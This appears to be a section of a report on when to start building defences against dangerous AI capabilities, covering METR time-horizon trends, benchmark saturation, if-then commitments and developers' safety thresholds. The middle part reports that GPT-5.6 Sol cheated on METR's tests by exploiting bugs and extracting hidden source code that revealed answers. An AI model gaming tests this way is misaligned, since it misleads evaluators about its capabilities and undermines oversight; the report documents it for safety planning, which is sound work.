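The horizon must double three times to grow from four-hour to 32-hour tasks, which takes 12 months if it doubles every four months and 24 months if it doubles every eight. To have a defence ready in time, the planner should start work when the horizon reaches X₁/2^(L/d). The table applies this formula to a defence that takes ten months to prepare, on the cautious assumption that serious harm begins as soon as models reach 32 hours.

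| Doubling time the planner assumes | Horizon at which work starts | Result if the true doubling time is four months | Result if it is eight months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four months | 5.7 hours | On time | Ten months early |
| Eight months | 13.5 hours | Five months late | On time |

Planners should use the shorter of two plausible doubling times unless the defence is very expensive or the harm is small. Overestimating growth means paying for the defence early and may mean having to maintain it for ten months, while underestimating growth leaves people unprotected for five months.

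Both doubling times are plausible on past data. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling time of 3.6 months), compared with threefold a year (7.6 months) before 2024. A planner who saw models with a four-hour horizon would have to start a ten-month defence within a month at the faster rate, but could wait more than a year at the slower one. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, but relying on that forecast would put people's safety at risk if it were wrong.

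The trend also has to measure a skill that the threat requires. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. AISI's separate trend is a better guide for hacking, but nobody has published a comparable one for laboratory work.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks. Its current set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the set "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

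The 32-hour threshold in the example is therefore outside the reliable range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes reconsidering long timelines when AI completes software projects that last several weeks. That trigger is even further outside the range, since two weeks of work is about 80 hours, or 2.3 doublings beyond 16 hours. A model could reach that level without METR's tests showing it.

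Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty is large compared with most lead times. The table converts it into months, using a four-month doubling time.

| Source of uncertainty | Range | Equivalent in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| Treatment of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours | More than 18 months |
| A consistent error in the human times | A factor of 2.3 either way | About five months either way |

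The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which notes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been noise. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure for a different reason. It cheated more than any other public model METR had tested, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the lowest estimate counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

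The factor of 2.3 comes from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The task times are noisy because people vary in how long they take, and because some tasks that nobody completed have only estimated times. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the task times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%.

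These errors matter less for the growth rate. In every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A planner can therefore define a trigger relative to an earlier model, for example as twice the horizon of Opus 4.6 on the same test. An error that affects all the human times equally then cancels out. The planner would still have to decide how dangerous a model with twice that horizon would be.

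A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the trend implies. He finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's trend would give many false alarms about office jobs. The objection is weaker for hacking because, as in METR's tests, it is clear at once whether an attempt has worked.

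Tests also take time. METR says its evaluations usually take one to two weeks, sometimes with a much longer wait before publication, and that it can't evaluate every important model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned in November that the skills relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. In the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher doubts that colleagues can create hard enough software tasks to keep up through 2026, and guesses that the time horizon will exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone can measure it.

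### When the trend changes

A trend can also change pace after a planner has set the start date. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

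Suppose a planner in October 2025 expected models to reach a dangerous score in 24 months and scheduled a ten-month defence to start in month 14. At 1.9 times the old pace, models would have reached that score in month 13, before the work began. The planner could have avoided this by recalculating the date every month, but only with access to the right data.

Much of the evidence for the faster pace comes from three models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace. An outside planner's trigger may therefore come months late, even if they read every published test.

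### If-then commitments

AI companies use triggers to decide when their models need stronger safeguards. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes this approach, which METR helped develop. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company must ensure that the model refuses such requests and that nobody can steal its parameters. If those safeguards aren't ready, the company stops developing more capable models until they are. By February 2025, up to 20 companies had promised to publish such policies.

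Painter, METR's policy director, argues that such commitments let people agree on a response without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away loses nothing by agreeing, because the company doesn't have to act unless its tests find the capability. He has also seen the commitments lead companies to hire more security staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay their next model.

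The promise to stop matters for lead times because a company that keeps it pauses its own progress until the safeguard is ready. The safeguard can then take two years without leaving a gap for that company's models. Hospitals and vaccine developers can't pause AI progress. Stopping can also be expensive. Painter cites a startup with about 30 employees that might have to move all of them from research to security.

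He also expected pressure to abandon the promise once other developers had equally dangerous models, since one company's pause might then do little good. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Without a guaranteed pause, the lead time of its safeguards matters again, so Anthropic has to start building them before it needs them.

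### How developers build in a margin

The Frontier Model Forum reports that several companies have tiered thresholds, which trigger action "well before intolerable risk levels are reached". Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each allowed for a different kind of delay or uncertainty.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *early-warning evaluations*, which are tests with an alert level set below the dangerous level. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models every time their effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. It intended the gap between the two levels to cover the progress a model might make between tests. That is sensible for deciding when to test again, but if an alert came three months before the danger, a defence that takes ten months to prepare would be seven months late.

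Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development closely by the time it reaches that threshold. In August 2026 it said its models had not reached it. In November METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that means 80% of the additional progress, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, just short of the threshold. But METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed it.

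Nobody can settle this from the published evidence, partly because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80%. The range is also so wide that the true figure could be well below or well above the threshold. In September, METR (2026) had also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten working days of access, but that work wasn't meant to check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. A company that waited for everyone to agree before beginning its security work would start far too late.

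OpenAI builds in a margin by treating a model as dangerous when it can't show otherwise. Its two main thresholds for hacking are High and Critical. A model is High if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it formally classified the model as Critical.

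This approach avoids waiting for proof, but it gave outsiders only 25 days between the first public doubt about Astra and its Critical designation. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to write one patch. The earlier High classification gave about seven months' notice, so a defence that takes ten months to prepare would still have been about three months late if work had started that day. However, the Critical designation didn't mean that harm had begun, because OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking skills.

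These margins allow for the time between tests, the company's own security work and uncertainty about test results. None appears to be based on the lead time of a defence outside the company. The Forum's list of its members' hacking thresholds contains no figure for how long hospitals, software maintainers or governments need to prepare. Meta comes closest, with a threshold for AI that can find and exploit critical flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". That threshold depends on how fast people patch, but a model meets it only when defenders are already too slow.

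Companies could fix this by asking outsiders for their lead times and adding an earlier tier. If software maintainers needed seven months to prepare for a Critical model, a company would estimate how much its models improve in seven months and set the earlier tier that far below the Critical threshold. It would then have to tell the maintainers when a model reached that tier, which might mean revealing the abilities of an unreleased model.

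### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025 by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. Acting on limited evidence may lead them to adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprepared, particularly if AI capabilities jump.

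Of the two triggers at the start of this section, the later one requires the planner to wait six more months. Waiting raises the share of correct alarms from 20% to 80% and saves almost $1.9 billion on unnecessary defences for each real threat, but it uses up more than half of the warning time. Whether the better evidence is worth the lost time depends on the monthly harm.

One response to the dilemma is to make if-then commitments, which let people settle in advance what evidence should count, so that they don't spend the warning time arguing about it. But a commitment that requires clear proof of danger can still take effect too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point about AI timelines, that the most important decisions may come before the evidence that would settle them. It also gives the opposing argument, that people could use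 a small chance of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution. A planner can limit that risk by stating the false-alarm rate and cost of each proposed trigger, as in the example.

Painter raises another problem with waiting for proof. Companies have usually argued that a model is safe because it fails certain dangerous tasks. For that argument to work, testers must keep making the tasks harder until the model fails, and such tasks are becoming difficult to create. He suggests that some triggers may have to rely on records of how people use AI or on incident reports. Usage records might still give useful warning, but a serious incident is often the harm that the defence was meant to prevent.

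In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) treat thresholds as deadlines. One threshold is the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. They want companies to have safeguards ready by then, including tools that detect AI agents misusing the company's computers. They say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so companies should start immediately.

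Counting back from a deadline is the right method, but the result is only as accurate as the estimates of the deadline and the preparation time. In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues projected that AI agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. A company that treated that as its deadline would have needed to begin two years of preparation in early 2025, slightly before the paper came out. The paper doesn't break down the two years by safeguard, but each safeguard needs its own start date because some must take much less time than others. A tool that limits how much computing an agent can use may take weeks, while Clymer and colleagues expect protection against the most capable attackers to take years.
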